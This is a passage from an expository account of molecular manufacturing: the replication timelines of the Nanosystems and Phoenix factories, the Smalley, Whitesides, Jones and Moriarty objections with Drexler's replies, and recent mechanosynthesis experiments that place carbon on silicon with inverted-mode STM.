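Being wrong about this would cause difficulties but would probably not make the factory unworkable. Phoenix, who did not rely on mills or on recovering chemical energy, allowed for over a hundred times as much heat per atom. His larger factory would give off about 200 kilowatts, and he calculated that less than two litres per second of a coolant carrying tiny capsules of ice could remove that heat.

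### Sixty doublings

Freitas and Merkle say the *Nanosystems* factory could copy itself in about an hour, but only if it can manufacture every part it contains. The first machine anyone builds will be very small, so much of the interest in the book as a route to sudden power depends on whether the factory meets that condition.

The last chapter of the book describes a minimal machine for working with diamondoid. It has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and fits in a space about 100 nanometres across. If all the atoms were carbon, it would weigh 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms, which is 10⁻¹⁸ to the nearest power of ten. Going from 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms to one kilogram takes about 60 doublings, since 2⁶⁰ is 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

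How long the growth takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Sixty doublings take two and a half days at one hour each, and about five years at 30 days each. The size of the first machine and the size of the goal matter much less. A first machine a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings, and thirty more doublings would turn one kilogram into a million tonnes. The one-hour figure comes from a mature factory with ten stages and fast mills, so there is no good reason to apply it to the first crude machine.

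Energy would eventually stop the growth. At 1.1 kilowatts per kilogram, a million tonnes of factories would give off 1.1 terawatts, about a third of the world's present electricity supply. At Phoenix's less efficient rate, the figure would be about 20 terawatts, as much as humanity now uses from all sources. This would limit total capacity but would not slow growth from a speck to a kilogram.

The arithmetic also assumes that enough of the copies work. Phoenix discusses a small assembler designed by Ralph Merkle that makes two copies of itself and then breaks apart to release them. If half the copies fail, each machine leaves one working descendant on average and the population doesn't grow, and if slightly more than half fail, the population dies out.

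The accuracy threshold for multiplication is sharp. The assembler's casing is a single sheet of 25 million carbon atoms, and one mistake could let in contaminants that ruin the work inside. Suppose this is the only way a copy can fail. At one error in 20 million operations, 29% of copies work and the line dies out. At one error in 100 million, 78% work, and the population reaches 10¹⁸ machines in about 93 generations. An outside observer might see years of failed copies at the lower accuracy and conclude that little was happening, even though a fivefold improvement would let the machines multiply.

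A missing part would be just as serious, even if the machines could make 99% of their parts themselves. If they could make everything they need except one tool tip, and a laboratory made a thousand of those tips a day, the population could grow by only a thousand machines a day, however quickly the machines made everything else. Reaching a kilogram would then take trillions of years.

### Phoenix's factory from a single fabricator

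Phoenix wanted to know how long it would take to get from one working machine to a useful factory. He assumed that a fabricator already existed, a programmable device about 200 nanometres wide that could build things as complex as itself out of diamondoid. He tried to make the rest of the factory as easy to engineer as possible. Outside the fabricators, the factory generally has no mechanical features smaller than about a nanometre, so an engineer can specify a shape and fill it with diamond. It uses no mills and very few sensors.

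In each production cycle, every fabricator makes one cube about as big as itself. Small cranes push eight cubes together to make one twice as wide, and larger cranes join those cubes in the same way. Ridges on the faces lock on contact, so joining them needs no glue, bolts or further chemistry. The last eight blocks, each about five centimetres wide, form a 10.5-centimetre cube that contains about 144 quadrillion of the original cubes. Because most of a factory is empty space, the factory would make its successor folded, and the successor would then unfold.

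With that many small machines, background radiation becomes a serious problem. Phoenix used Drexler's estimate that a cubic micrometre of small parts has up to a 3% chance of damage in a year. At that rate, a five-micrometre cube of machinery with no spares has a 98% chance of failing within a year. Phoenix therefore gave each group of eight fabricators a ninth as a spare, and did the same at the next three levels. Even so, radiation would spoil about ten billion cubes in every production cycle of the full-sized factory, and neighbouring fabricators would have to make replacements.

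| | *Nanosystems* factory | Phoenix's factory |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | About 1 kg | 9.4 kg |
| Output per cycle | About 1 kg | Up to 4 kg |
| Length of a cycle | About 1 hour | About 3 hours |
| Waste heat | 1.1 kW | About 200 kW |
| How it makes the smallest blocks | Mills, one operation per station | One programmable fabricator per block |
| Time to copy itself | About 1 hour, if it can make all its parts | 9 to 12 hours |

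The cycle time is the least certain number in the design. Merkle calculated that his assembler would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms, mostly because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid. He thought its mechanisms could run ten times faster without that restriction, which would cut the time to about three hours. He later told Phoenix that another tenfold increase in speed "should work if you're careful". Phoenix kept the three-hour figure and called it "plausible, though not defensible".

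He then worked out the growth from one fabricator, with each device building another of twice its capacity. The first twelve doublings, to 4,096 fabricators, take two cycles each. Beyond that size, the devices need computers, spares and walls, which add mass without making anything, so each of the remaining 44 doublings takes at least five cycles. The total is between 250 and 300 cycles, or about 40 days at three hours per cycle, if every design works the first time.

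If a cycle took three days instead, the same growth would take more than two years. Redesign could also cause delays. If just ten of the roughly 60 different devices in the sequence needed a month of correction each, that would add ten months to the 40 days. Phoenix was aware of this, but he thought most of the devices would need little new engineering. In 1996 Ted Kaehler had argued that the need to test each new product would prevent a sudden jump in capability. Phoenix replied that a factory able to build a prototype in hours would let engineers debug hardware almost as they debug software. That reply is strong for products made by a working factory but weaker for the first few devices, when a single fabricator would depend on carbon nanotubes for power and glass needles for raw material, all of which somebody would have to line up under a microscope.

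The 40 days also start very late in development, once a first fabricator exists. Phoenix observed that nobody can individually test half a billion chemical operations, so anyone who had built such a fabricator would already have computer-controlled reactions that almost always worked. They would also know how to make many shapes of diamond, seal surfaces and release finished parts. Assuming a first fabricator therefore means assuming that most of the chemistry is already solved. Phoenix's calculation is good evidence that the last stage could be quick, but it doesn't estimate how long the earlier stages would take, and he didn't claim that it did.

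### Machines that could come first

Drexler approached the missing part of the route by working backward from the mature factory, asking what simpler machine could build it, then what could build that machine. A small diamondoid device with a clean, unreactive interior would build the factory. A softer machine that works in solution would build that device, and the softer machine would be made from molecular blocks that either assemble themselves or are placed one at a time with a probe.

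Each step back relaxes some requirement. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's minimal machine could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, an error rate ten million times higher than he expected of mature systems. At that rate, with 20 million atoms to place, about 82% of copies would be flawless. However, the detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* are mostly about the last machines in the sequence, which are stiff and work in a vacuum. The machines that have to be built first are soft and wet, and their behavior is much harder to calculate.

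The 2023 workshop at Foresight Institute concentrated on those first machines. Its report acknowledges that manufacturing by positioning individual atoms "remains unrealized several decades later". Most of its designs instead use blocks a few nanometres wide, which assemble themselves from simpler molecules and are then moved into position. As in Drexler's idea for a first printer, large blocks make up for a floppy arm. With blocks five nanometres wide, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would have to stray 2.5 nanometres to get halfway to the next site, which is more than twelve times its typical error according to the thermal-error formula. Chemists can also design the blocks to react only with each other, so the work can take place in a liquid at room temperature.

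In one version of the workshop's molecular printer, a solution of identical blocks would flow past a probe until one stuck to the tip through an adapter, a molecule that holds the block at the correct angle. The probe would move the block to its site, wait for it to bond, and pull away. A voltage would then release the used adapter, and the next solution would flow in. Because the adapter fixes the angle, the probe would only have to move in three directions and never have to turn the block.

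The printer is slow. If each block took a minute, a device made of 10,000 blocks would take a week, and the probe could make only one device at a time. A "molecular breadboard" would avoid this by not using a probe. Blocks would attach to chosen points, perhaps 14 nanometres apart, on an open sheet of DNA, which would then fold and bring the blocks together so that they bond. Folding and assembly might take hours, but trillions of sheets could go through this at once in the same liquid. Another proposal is to add protein blocks one kind at a time, each designed to fit only the structure already built. Its proposers suggested about 30 different proteins as a useful first demonstration, roughly the number in the motor and tail of a bacterium.

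The fourth design stays closest to Drexler's original plan and would use scanning probe microscopes to place blocks directly. Its proposers argued that a few microscopes would be enough, rather than thousands running in parallel, if they could build a handful of small productive machines. Those machines would then build others faster than any microscope could.

At first, none of these tools would make diamondoid. The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose long-term goal was to build a diamondoid factory, accepted that manufacturing systems could be made of DNA or other biological molecules. But it held that the products of such systems could never approach diamondoid in strength or stiffness. That is an objection to making these systems the final goal, but a much weaker objection to using them as first tools.

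The workshop's report leaves open whether its designs could make working machines at all. All the designs could in principle make atomically precise structures, but these might be static objects, such as membranes with pores, rather than gears and motors that do controlled work. A molecular printer also isn't made of the blocks it prints, since its probe and plumbing are made by conventional manufacturing. A laboratory that wanted twice as many printers would have to buy them. The sixty doublings could start only when one of these tools had produced a machine able to build another like itself.

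## Smalley's objections and the replies

Both the 1992 factory and Phoenix's version depend on tools that make one chosen bond after another with almost no mistakes. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, thought no such tool could exist. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and said that *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into nanotechnology in 1991. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he named two obstacles to assemblers, "fat fingers and sticky fingers". He brought them to a wide readership in September 2001 with *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American, where he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's molecular robots would arrive.

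### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's fat-fingers objection is that there isn't room around a reaction site for all the fingers a machine would need. When two molecules react, the atoms near the one that forms a new bond also move, as their own bonds stretch and bend. Smalley argued that a machine would have to control all these atoms at once, with a finger for each. Fingers are made of atoms too, so they can't be thinner than the atoms they hold.

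The sticky-fingers objection is that an atom bonded to a tool strongly enough to be carried may stay on the tool when the tool pulls away. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, made both objections in the same issue of the magazine, in *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001). He compared the sticking problem to building a watch from parts coated in glue.

Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003. Chemical & Engineering News printed it that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed "Smalley fingers". His plan since 1981 had been to position reactive molecules, whose atoms need no fingers because they are already bonded to each other.

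Smalley's fat fingers objection rules out a machine that grips every atom in a reaction separately, but it doesn't prove that molecular assembly is impossible, because a tool doesn't have to work that way. To remove a hydrogen atom from silicon, for example, an operator only has to steer one molecule with a reactive carbon at its end.

In his last letter, Smalley objected more generally that a reaction follows a path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" and a robot arm moves in only a few of those dimensions. He was right about the dimensions, since twenty atoms have sixty coordinates and an arm sets about six of them, three for position and three for angle. But the arm doesn't need to control the other 54 if the atoms have time to settle. Atoms in a molecule vibrate roughly ten trillion times a second, so even at a million operations a second they vibrate ten million times per operation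 and keep falling into the lowest-energy arrangement within reach. Chemists working with flasks control none of the sixty coordinates, and many of their reactions still give mainly one product. The arm is less reliable where the atoms could easily settle into more than one arrangement.

The fat fingers objection is much stronger as a claim of difficulty, because tools need room even if they have no fingers. One reaction in *Nanosystems* uses two tools at once to remove a tightly held hydrogen atom. The first bonds from the side to the carbon under the hydrogen, which weakens the hydrogen's bond, and the second then takes the hydrogen from above. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist, objected to this reaction in a discussion under Richard Jones's blog post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* (2005). He said that published diamond tips had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and that even a radius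 of one nanometre would leave too little room for the reaction as drawn.

Geometry supports him. Two round tips approaching one point at right angles will hit each other before reaching it, unless each ends in a spike at least 0.4 times as long as the tip's radius. The spike would have to be at least 12 nanometres long for the blunter tip and 0.4 nanometres for the sharper one. The reactive end in Drexler's drawing is two carbon atoms long, or roughly 0.3 nanometres. A longer spike would fit but would also bend more.

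The computer scientist Hal Finney replied that the drawing shows a mature technology, so the bluntness of present tips doesn't count against it. Moriarty answered that surface physics limits the shape of any tip, however advanced the equipment that makes it. Finney was right that the drawing was meant to show a mature technology, but a design that needs an arbitrarily sharp tool is of little use until somebody shows that the tool would be stable.

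The sticky fingers objection also fails as a claim of impossibility, because a load that binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool will tend to stay on the workpiece. At room temperature, once the load has had time to settle on either side, a binding advantage of 0.1 electronvolts for the workpiece leaves about one load in 50 on the tool, and an advantage of 0.5 electronvolts leaves one in 250 million.

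A tool can also weaken its own bond to the atom it carries. A drawing that Drexler supplied for the 2003 exchange shows a device depositing carbon, which is held to the tool by a double bond. The carbon first bonds to the workpiece, then the tool twists by 90 degrees to break one part of the double bond and pulls away to break the other. Mechanosynthesis experiments on silicon in 2025 and 2026 are also evidence against the objection.

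The sticky fingers objection reduces to a restriction on materials. A load must bind more strongly to the tool than to its source, and more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, unless the machine supplies the missing energy by pushing, pulling or twisting. Each new kind of load needs its own combination of source, tool and workpiece materials, and a suitable one may not exist.

### Enzymes, water and "a very, very short list"

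Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would carry something like an enzyme on the end of its arm. He agreed that such a machine could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, so the machine could not make anything that water destroys. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one.

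Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and groups of atoms fixed beside the reactive site would do what a solvent or an enzyme's pocket does. He said little about which groups would suit which reactions.

The claim that controlled chemistry needs water is wrong. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) cites an experiment in which Hla and co-workers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. It also notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis operates in a boundary region with an electric field of more than 20 million volts per metre, not in a watery environment. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he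 had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions but of none willing to endorse this argument for them. Moriarty, a critic of Drexler, later said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had raised other important criticisms but misunderstood key aspects of the idea.

Smalley made his best point in his final letter. Drexler had said that if a reaction gives the wrong product, one must change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reliable reactions would form "anything but a very, very short list".

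A rough calculation shows which reactions would be suitable. Drexler claimed that, with suitably chosen reactants, a machine could carry out a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches. Suppose two molecules held in position have ten trillion chances to react each second. If the energy barrier is 0.3 electronvolts, they will react within a microsecond almost every time. If it is 0.5 electronvolts, they will take about 25 microseconds on average, so in a machine that allows only one microsecond, the reaction will fail to happen in time 96% of the time. Every possible unwanted reaction must also be very unlikely. Keeping the chance of any one unwanted reaction below one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier of about 1.3 electronvolts. Even the one in 100 million chance that Drexler allowed for his minimal machine requires a barrier of 0.9 electronvolts.

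The wanted reaction must occur easily without competing reactions doing the same. Controlling the molecules' positions helps, because pressing two together can lower the barrier to the wanted reaction, while distance keeps other possible partners apart. But the atoms next to the target are always within reach, and only detailed calculation or experiment can show whether they will take part in the reaction.

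The evidence available at the time was discouraging. Freitas and Merkle had studied a tool for adding pairs of carbon atoms to diamond. According to a commenter on Jones's blog, the work took more than five years of computer time and produced a tool that might succeed 20% of the time. At that rate, it would succeed ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. But this was only one early tool, and Smalley did not estimate how long the list was.

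A short list would rule out a universal assembler, but Drexler told Moriarty that this term was a "straw man" when critics used it. Moriarty cited the broad claims in *Engines of Creation*, and Freitas and Merkle, who wrote of arranging elements from "the entire periodic table". The nanofactory only needs a list long enough to make useful diamondoid parts, including its own.

The two men also argued about politics, which may be why they discussed so few specific chemical reactions. Drexler thought failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. Smalley feared that talk of runaway replicators would turn the public against nanotechnology, and he ended by accusing Drexler and his colleagues of having "scared our children".

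### Biology as the better model

Whitesides mainly argued that the cell's way of making machines, as chains that fold by themselves, was "probably unbeatable for its efficiency", whereas an assembler would have to place everything in three dimensions. A cell also needs about 300 genes to copy itself, and nobody knew how to translate that into mechanical parts. Neither point depends on the objections about fingers or water. He expected that artificial nanomachines might end up looking much like biological ones.

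One of his examples, the enzyme triose phosphate isomerase, shows both the strength and the limits of the comparison. It is "perfect", meaning that no catalyst could do its job better, because it reacts with molecules about as fast as they drift into it. A conveyor that delivered molecules directly would not have that limit, so a machine with one might be faster than a perfect enzyme. Whitesides himself noted that biological structures are generally weak, conduct electricity poorly and work only in a narrow range of conditions.

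So far, the field has developed more as he expected. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, an early admirer of *Engines of Creation*, wrote in a July 2026 update to his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995) that even people whom Drexler inspired had ended up with projects that were "more wet, stochastic and dirty". This is good evidence that the wet route is easier to start on, and Drexler also prefers it for the early stages. It is weaker evidence about diamondoid machines, because few people have tried to make them. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) counted "zero years" of intense research on such machinery.

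### Jones's six challenges

Richard Jones's criticism is harder to answer because he claims less. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that Drexler's approach contradicts no physical law but is "the least likely to deliver results" of the available routes. Small parts shake constantly and surfaces attract each other strongly. Biology exploits both effects, while a rigid machine has to resist them. The distinction between difficult and impossible was easily lost. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out that when IEEE Spectrum published an article by Jones in 2008, its contents page carried the line that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics".

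After a public debate at Nottingham in August 2005, Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

| Problem | Jones's worry | Research he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Small parts | Surfaces rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond clusters have a graphite-like skin | Quantum-chemistry calculations for specific machine parts |
| Thermal motion | Supports and mountings wobble as much as the parts they hold | Simulations of whole mechanisms, with their mountings, at working temperature |
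| Friction | Moving parts lose energy as heat, and simulations gave more friction than *Nanosystems* did | A study of existing friction research, then simulations of driven machines |
| Motor | Drexler described his electrostatic motor only in outline | An atom-by-atom design, then tests |
| Sealed interior | Water and oxygen could enter along with the raw materials | A rigid valve or pump that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out the rest |
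| Route | Soft, wet tools and hard, dry ones need incompatible conditions | A concrete plan for the transition, and work with microscopists on direct mechanosynthesis |

Small parts are a problem because such a large share of their atoms is on the surface. In a diamond cube one micrometre wide, about one atom in 1,900 is on the surface, compared with about one in four in a cube two nanometres wide. Freitas and Merkle replied that most diamond nanocrystals don't turn to graphite if something such as hydrogen caps their surfaces. A participant in the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* observed that adamantane, a molecule of ten carbon atoms in the same arrangement as diamond, is stable with its hydrogen on. This is a good answer for compact, finished parts, but it is less reassuring for strained shapes such as gears, or for half-built parts, since a tool has to strip hydrogen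 from a site before it can add anything there.

Jones accepted Drexler's method for calculating thermal error but pointed out that *Nanosystems* had applied it only to the tip of an arm, and other parts add to the error. By that method, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre almost never misses, but ten such parts joined end to end would miss about one placement in 20. This problem limits the design but doesn't rule it out, because ten of the thick diamond rods, each with a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, would still be accurate enough.

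On friction, Freitas and Merkle cited superlubricity, in which two surfaces slide very easily because their rows of atoms don't line up and lock. Experimenters have demonstrated such low friction at this scale. However, Jones also worried about how the problems interact. A component can pass every test alone and still fail inside a machine, because friction makes heat, and heat makes a part more likely to rearrange itself into a more stable shape, which could then increase the friction.

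Freitas and Merkle called the difficulties "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration added the criticisms by Jones and Moriarty to its own list of unsolved problems, which it described as "almost certainly incomplete". Jones said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology if he had to referee it, but would suggest spending $2 million on preliminary studies and reconsidering after two years. Most of the work he asked for was calculation and design, which a capable AI could do without a laboratory. However, he insisted that researchers check their simulations against reality wherever they could.

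### What a reaction sequence must specify

The most detailed argument began when Moriarty sent Phoenix an eight-page letter in late 2004. Jones announced it in another post, *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, and the correspondence grew to 56 pages. Moriarty criticized a scheme by Robert Freitas for making the first diamond-building tool. A useful tool molecule is far too small for a microscope to hold, so Freitas proposed using hot gas to grow a diamond handle on it, shaped like an upside-down pyramid.

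Moriarty replied that experimenters had grown diamond crystals from seed molecules, but never in that shape. Phoenix pointed to Freitas's second option, pressing a broken probe tip onto the tool molecule until the two bonded. Freitas had already called the result "an inferior tool", because nobody could control how many molecules attached or at what angle.

Jones thought this was typical of Drexler's supporters: "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". Engineers often work this way, and it is sensible when there are many alternatives, but Moriarty argued that there were few. When Phoenix suggested replacing any surface whose atoms rearranged themselves, Moriarty answered that the atoms of nearly all surfaces do. A suitable surface must have almost no dangling bonds, atoms that stay where the tool puts them, and bonds that point in definite directions. Hydrogen-covered diamond and silicon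 qualify, and Moriarty accepted that a limited number of mechanosynthetic steps should be possible on them.

Moriarty also asked what a machine would have to do to add carbon at one chosen site. He listed seven steps, in which the microscope has to put down one tool molecule, pick up another, and find the same site again to within an atom's width. If each step worked 99% of the time, one full cycle would work 93% of the time, but fifty cycles in a row would work only 3% of the time. A microscope with two probes could avoid the swap, but both tools would still need recharging. He thought that achieving even this within five years was "hopelessly optimistic".

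Phoenix designed his factory by treating the fabricator as a box that turns instructions into diamond parts. Moriarty objected that the chemistry inside the box determines which surfaces and shapes the rest of the factory can use. If he is right, design-ahead has another weakness. Phoenix replied that some properties, such as mass, can safely be separated from the chemistry, as can many mechanical properties above a few nanometres. Both could be right, since a beam's strength may carry over from one design to another even if the shape of a bearing's surface does not.

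Moriarty came out of the argument more critical of molecular manufacturing, but he and Freitas agreed to keep working together. He also offered to try one or two steps in his laboratory if anyone found a plausible mechanism. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials. He considered silicon more promising than diamond because large, flat, nearly flawless silicon surfaces are easier to prepare. He estimated optimistically that microscopes might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but he saw no prospect of scaling up the process by then.

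### The 2006 review

In his 2003 letters, Drexler called for an independent scientific review. The National Research Council's committee came close to providing one, although its original task was only to judge whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. It found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, then chose to consider machines that could build complex systems with molecular precision.

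The committee did not adopt Smalley's position or call the proposed factories impossible. It likened them to highly miniaturised scanning probes, or to ribosomes that build in two or three dimensions. It said they would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. In its concluding paragraph, the committee wrote that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could perform, their error rates, their speed or their efficiency, so nobody could say with confidence how complex or how perfect the products would be. It added that the best research path was also unpredictable.

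It did not name particular experiments but recommended funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". Carrying out a reaction whose energy barrier researchers had already calculated, and counting the failures, would meet that standard, whereas spelling out a company's name in xenon atoms would not. Three hundred successes in a row would show only that the error rate was probably below 1%. Showing that it was below one in 100 million, the rate Drexler allowed for his minimal machine, would take about 300 million successes in a row, or 570 years at one a minute.

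## Experiments that place and remove single atoms by mechanical force

In 2003, the year Drexler and Smalley published their letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University moved single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. They used an atomic force microscope, which resembles an STM but measures the force between its tip and the surface instead of a current. At about 78 degrees above absolute zero, they gently pressed the tip onto a chosen silicon atom and pulled the atom out. They also filled a hole of this kind with a silicon atom from the tip. This was much harder than sliding xenon across nickel, because silicon atoms have strong covalent bonds to their neighbours. But the group could not control how the last few atoms of the tip were arranged, and the tip was both the tool and the source of silicon atoms.

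In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Freitas and Merkle specified every atom of nine molecular tools that nobody had yet made. The tools consist of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, and the paper calculated 65 reaction sequences for them. One tool removes hydrogen atoms, one puts them back, one adds carbon atoms in pairs, and the other six serve as handles or carry smaller groups. In theory, the nine tools can build diamond, make one another and recharge themselves after use, starting from simple gases such as methane and acetylene. That made the set a much better target for experimenters than a single reaction would have been. But the set can't make its own first tools, so somebody would have to produce those by ordinary chemistry.

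The same year, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Philip Moriarty at Nottingham about $3 million for five years of tests on such reactions. His group did its clearest work on silicon instead of diamond. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of the group's experiments. The top atoms of the silicon surface pair up, and each pair tilts like a seesaw. With no voltage applied, the microscope could reverse a pair's tilt by pulling on it. But in hundreds of trials on an undisturbed surface, a neighbouring pair always flipped too, and every atom stayed bonded where it was.

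The group also tried to move a hydrogen atom from the tip to a chosen silicon atom, "with no success". Two other groups succeeded in 2017. Taleana Huff, who led one of those experiments, later joined the company that has since made the most progress in mechanosynthesis.

Alonso Perez and colleagues blame the tip for most of the difficulty. Microscopists usually repair a bad tip by pushing it into the surface, which rearranges its end uncontrollably. One tip that gave excellent images of single atoms looked badly mangled under an electron microscope, presumably because a single protruding atom had produced the images. Such a tip is good enough for imaging, but depositing an atom changes the tip, so the next operation starts with a different tool. When the Nottingham group used a copper tip to deposit copper atoms, reliable runs of single atoms were "the exception rather than the norm". The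 group did build a tight triangle of three atoms by depositing them from above, whereas pushing atoms together sideways had always produced a line.

### Swapping the tip and the surface

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, avoided the problem by swapping the roles of the microscope's two sides. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The parent company and the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund paid for the work. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the company's main papers.

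An ordinary STM moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, whereas in inverted-mode STM the moving probe is flat and the sharp objects stand on the surface beneath it. To make the probes, Barrera and colleagues etched silicon into pyramids about 0.2 millimetres tall and heated them to 1,200 °C in a vacuum for five minutes. The heat blunted each peak from a radius of less than 20 nanometres to about a micrometre and left a clean, flat terrace on top, which serves as the build site. The terrace is tens of nanometres across, and its atoms lie in the regular pattern of a silicon crystal. Reheating a probe cleans it, and operators can repeat this at least a dozen times.

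The tools are molecules on a second piece of silicon. Each has a small rigid cage, like adamantane's but with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, with an iodine atom on the end to stop them from reacting too soon. Chemists make the molecules in flasks and evaporate a thin scattering of them onto the surface. Some don't land upright, but those that do stand tallest, so the flat probe mostly detects them.

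The current through one upright molecule produces an image of the terrace above it, much as a record of the gap between a pin and a flat plate passing over it would trace the plate's underside. The image is detailed enough to show single missing hydrogen atoms. Moving the probe to another molecule is like changing tips, except that the operators can immediately look at the same build site again. They can also tell when a tool molecule has lost its iodine, because it then gives a taller and blurrier image. Ultraviolet light is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, and it produced the same change, which is good evidence for this interpretation.

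To remove a hydrogen atom from a hydrogen-covered probe, the operators first raise the voltage to about 4 volts, which knocks the iodine off a tool and leaves a carbon radical. They line the radical up with the chosen hydrogen and set the voltage to zero so that no current flows. Then they bring the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer, pull them apart and take a new image. If nothing has changed, they go 0.05 nanometres deeper and try again. In the example Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the hydrogen moved to the tool after an approach of 0.35 nanometres. An unused tool nearby then gave a sharp image of the result.

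This arrangement also avoids Moriarty's objection that real tips are too blunt for the reactions in *Nanosystems*. A probe with a radius of a micrometre is far blunter than the ones he criticised, but this does no harm because the sharp part is a molecule standing on the other side. All the experiments took place in an extremely good vacuum, most at about four degrees above absolute zero (4 K).

### Removing hydrogen and adding carbon

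In the first round, the operators removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but in seven of those it was the wrong atom, so they hit their target in only 20 of 28 trials (71%). In the one remaining trial, a tool seems to have broken between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a wide area. In a second round, aimed at making another reactive site opposite the first, they removed one hydrogen atom in all 24 trials and the right one in 21. Removing a single hydrogen atom was therefore more reliable than removing the intended one. Some misses are easy to correct, because scanning can make a reactive site hop from one silicon atom of a pair to the other.

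Cowie and colleagues used the same kind of tool to add material. They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the build site, on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon. They then positioned a tool without its iodine under the site, set the voltage to zero and brought the tool and site together. By their calculations, one end of the carbon pair first bonds to one of the exposed silicon atoms, and as the tool and site separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks and the loose end of the pair swings across to the other exposed atom. The carbon bridged the trough as intended in 184 of 197 attempts.

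For this to work, the carbon must detach from the germanium and stay on the silicon, which is the step Smalley questioned in his sticky-fingers objection. The calculated bond strengths were 5.200 electronvolts for carbon-germanium and 5.139 for carbon-silicon. This would slightly favour the carbon staying on the tool, but the difference is within the usual error of such calculations. In the experiments, the tool worked 93% of the time. A designer who relied on the two calculated values alone might have rejected it.

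The team placed nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X, using a fresh tool for each pair. Carbon pairs on the surface stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 K. When the team positioned a new tool under a carbon pair it had already placed, instead of under bare silicon, the second pair bonded to the first. This made a chain of four carbon atoms with both ends attached to the surface, a structure nobody had reported before.

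The table follows a pattern of eight carbon atoms, two such chains side by side, from start to finish.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

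At these yields, an operator who started from prepared sites and corrected no errors would complete the whole pattern about 70% of the time. The yields count only approaches that produced a reaction. If an approach changed nothing, the team repeated it more deeply, so the yields do not give the chance that a single approach works.

The last step has the lowest yield, but the intervals overlap, so the drop could be chance. However, one wrong product kept appearing at this step, which is some reason to think the drop is real. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the new carbon sometimes bonds to the neighboring finished chain. Such crowding would matter much more in a solid, where almost every new atom has finished structure beside it.

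Of the 24 failures in 351 attempts, nine happened because the tool removed a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of depositing its carbon. A silicon atom seems to have come out of the surface only once.

### Changing what a tool does

The same tool behaved very differently on bare silicon, without the covering of hydrogen. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that it donated its carbon in 107 of 197 trials (54%) and pulled out a silicon atom in many of the others. The carbon could also settle in any of three positions. Because the chance of getting a chosen result was only 40–60%, the team could aim for about five steps in a row at most. At 60% per step, all five would succeed about 8% of the time.

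Once the carbon has bonded to the surface, a chain of bonds connects the tool to the probe, and one or more of them must break when the two sides separate. The carbon can come off the germanium and stay on the surface, or it can come off the silicon and leave both sides as they were. The silicon atom can also come away from the crystal. Each of the two carbon bonds takes about 5.2 electronvolts to break. A surface silicon atom has three bonds to the crystal, each worth 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts. Breaking all three at once would take 6.5 to 7.8 electronvolts, more than either carbon bond, but breaking them one after another is much easier. Small differences in position can therefore decide which atom leaves. Hydrogen on the surface makes the outcomes far less evenly split, since the tool almost never removed silicon from a hydrogen-covered surface.

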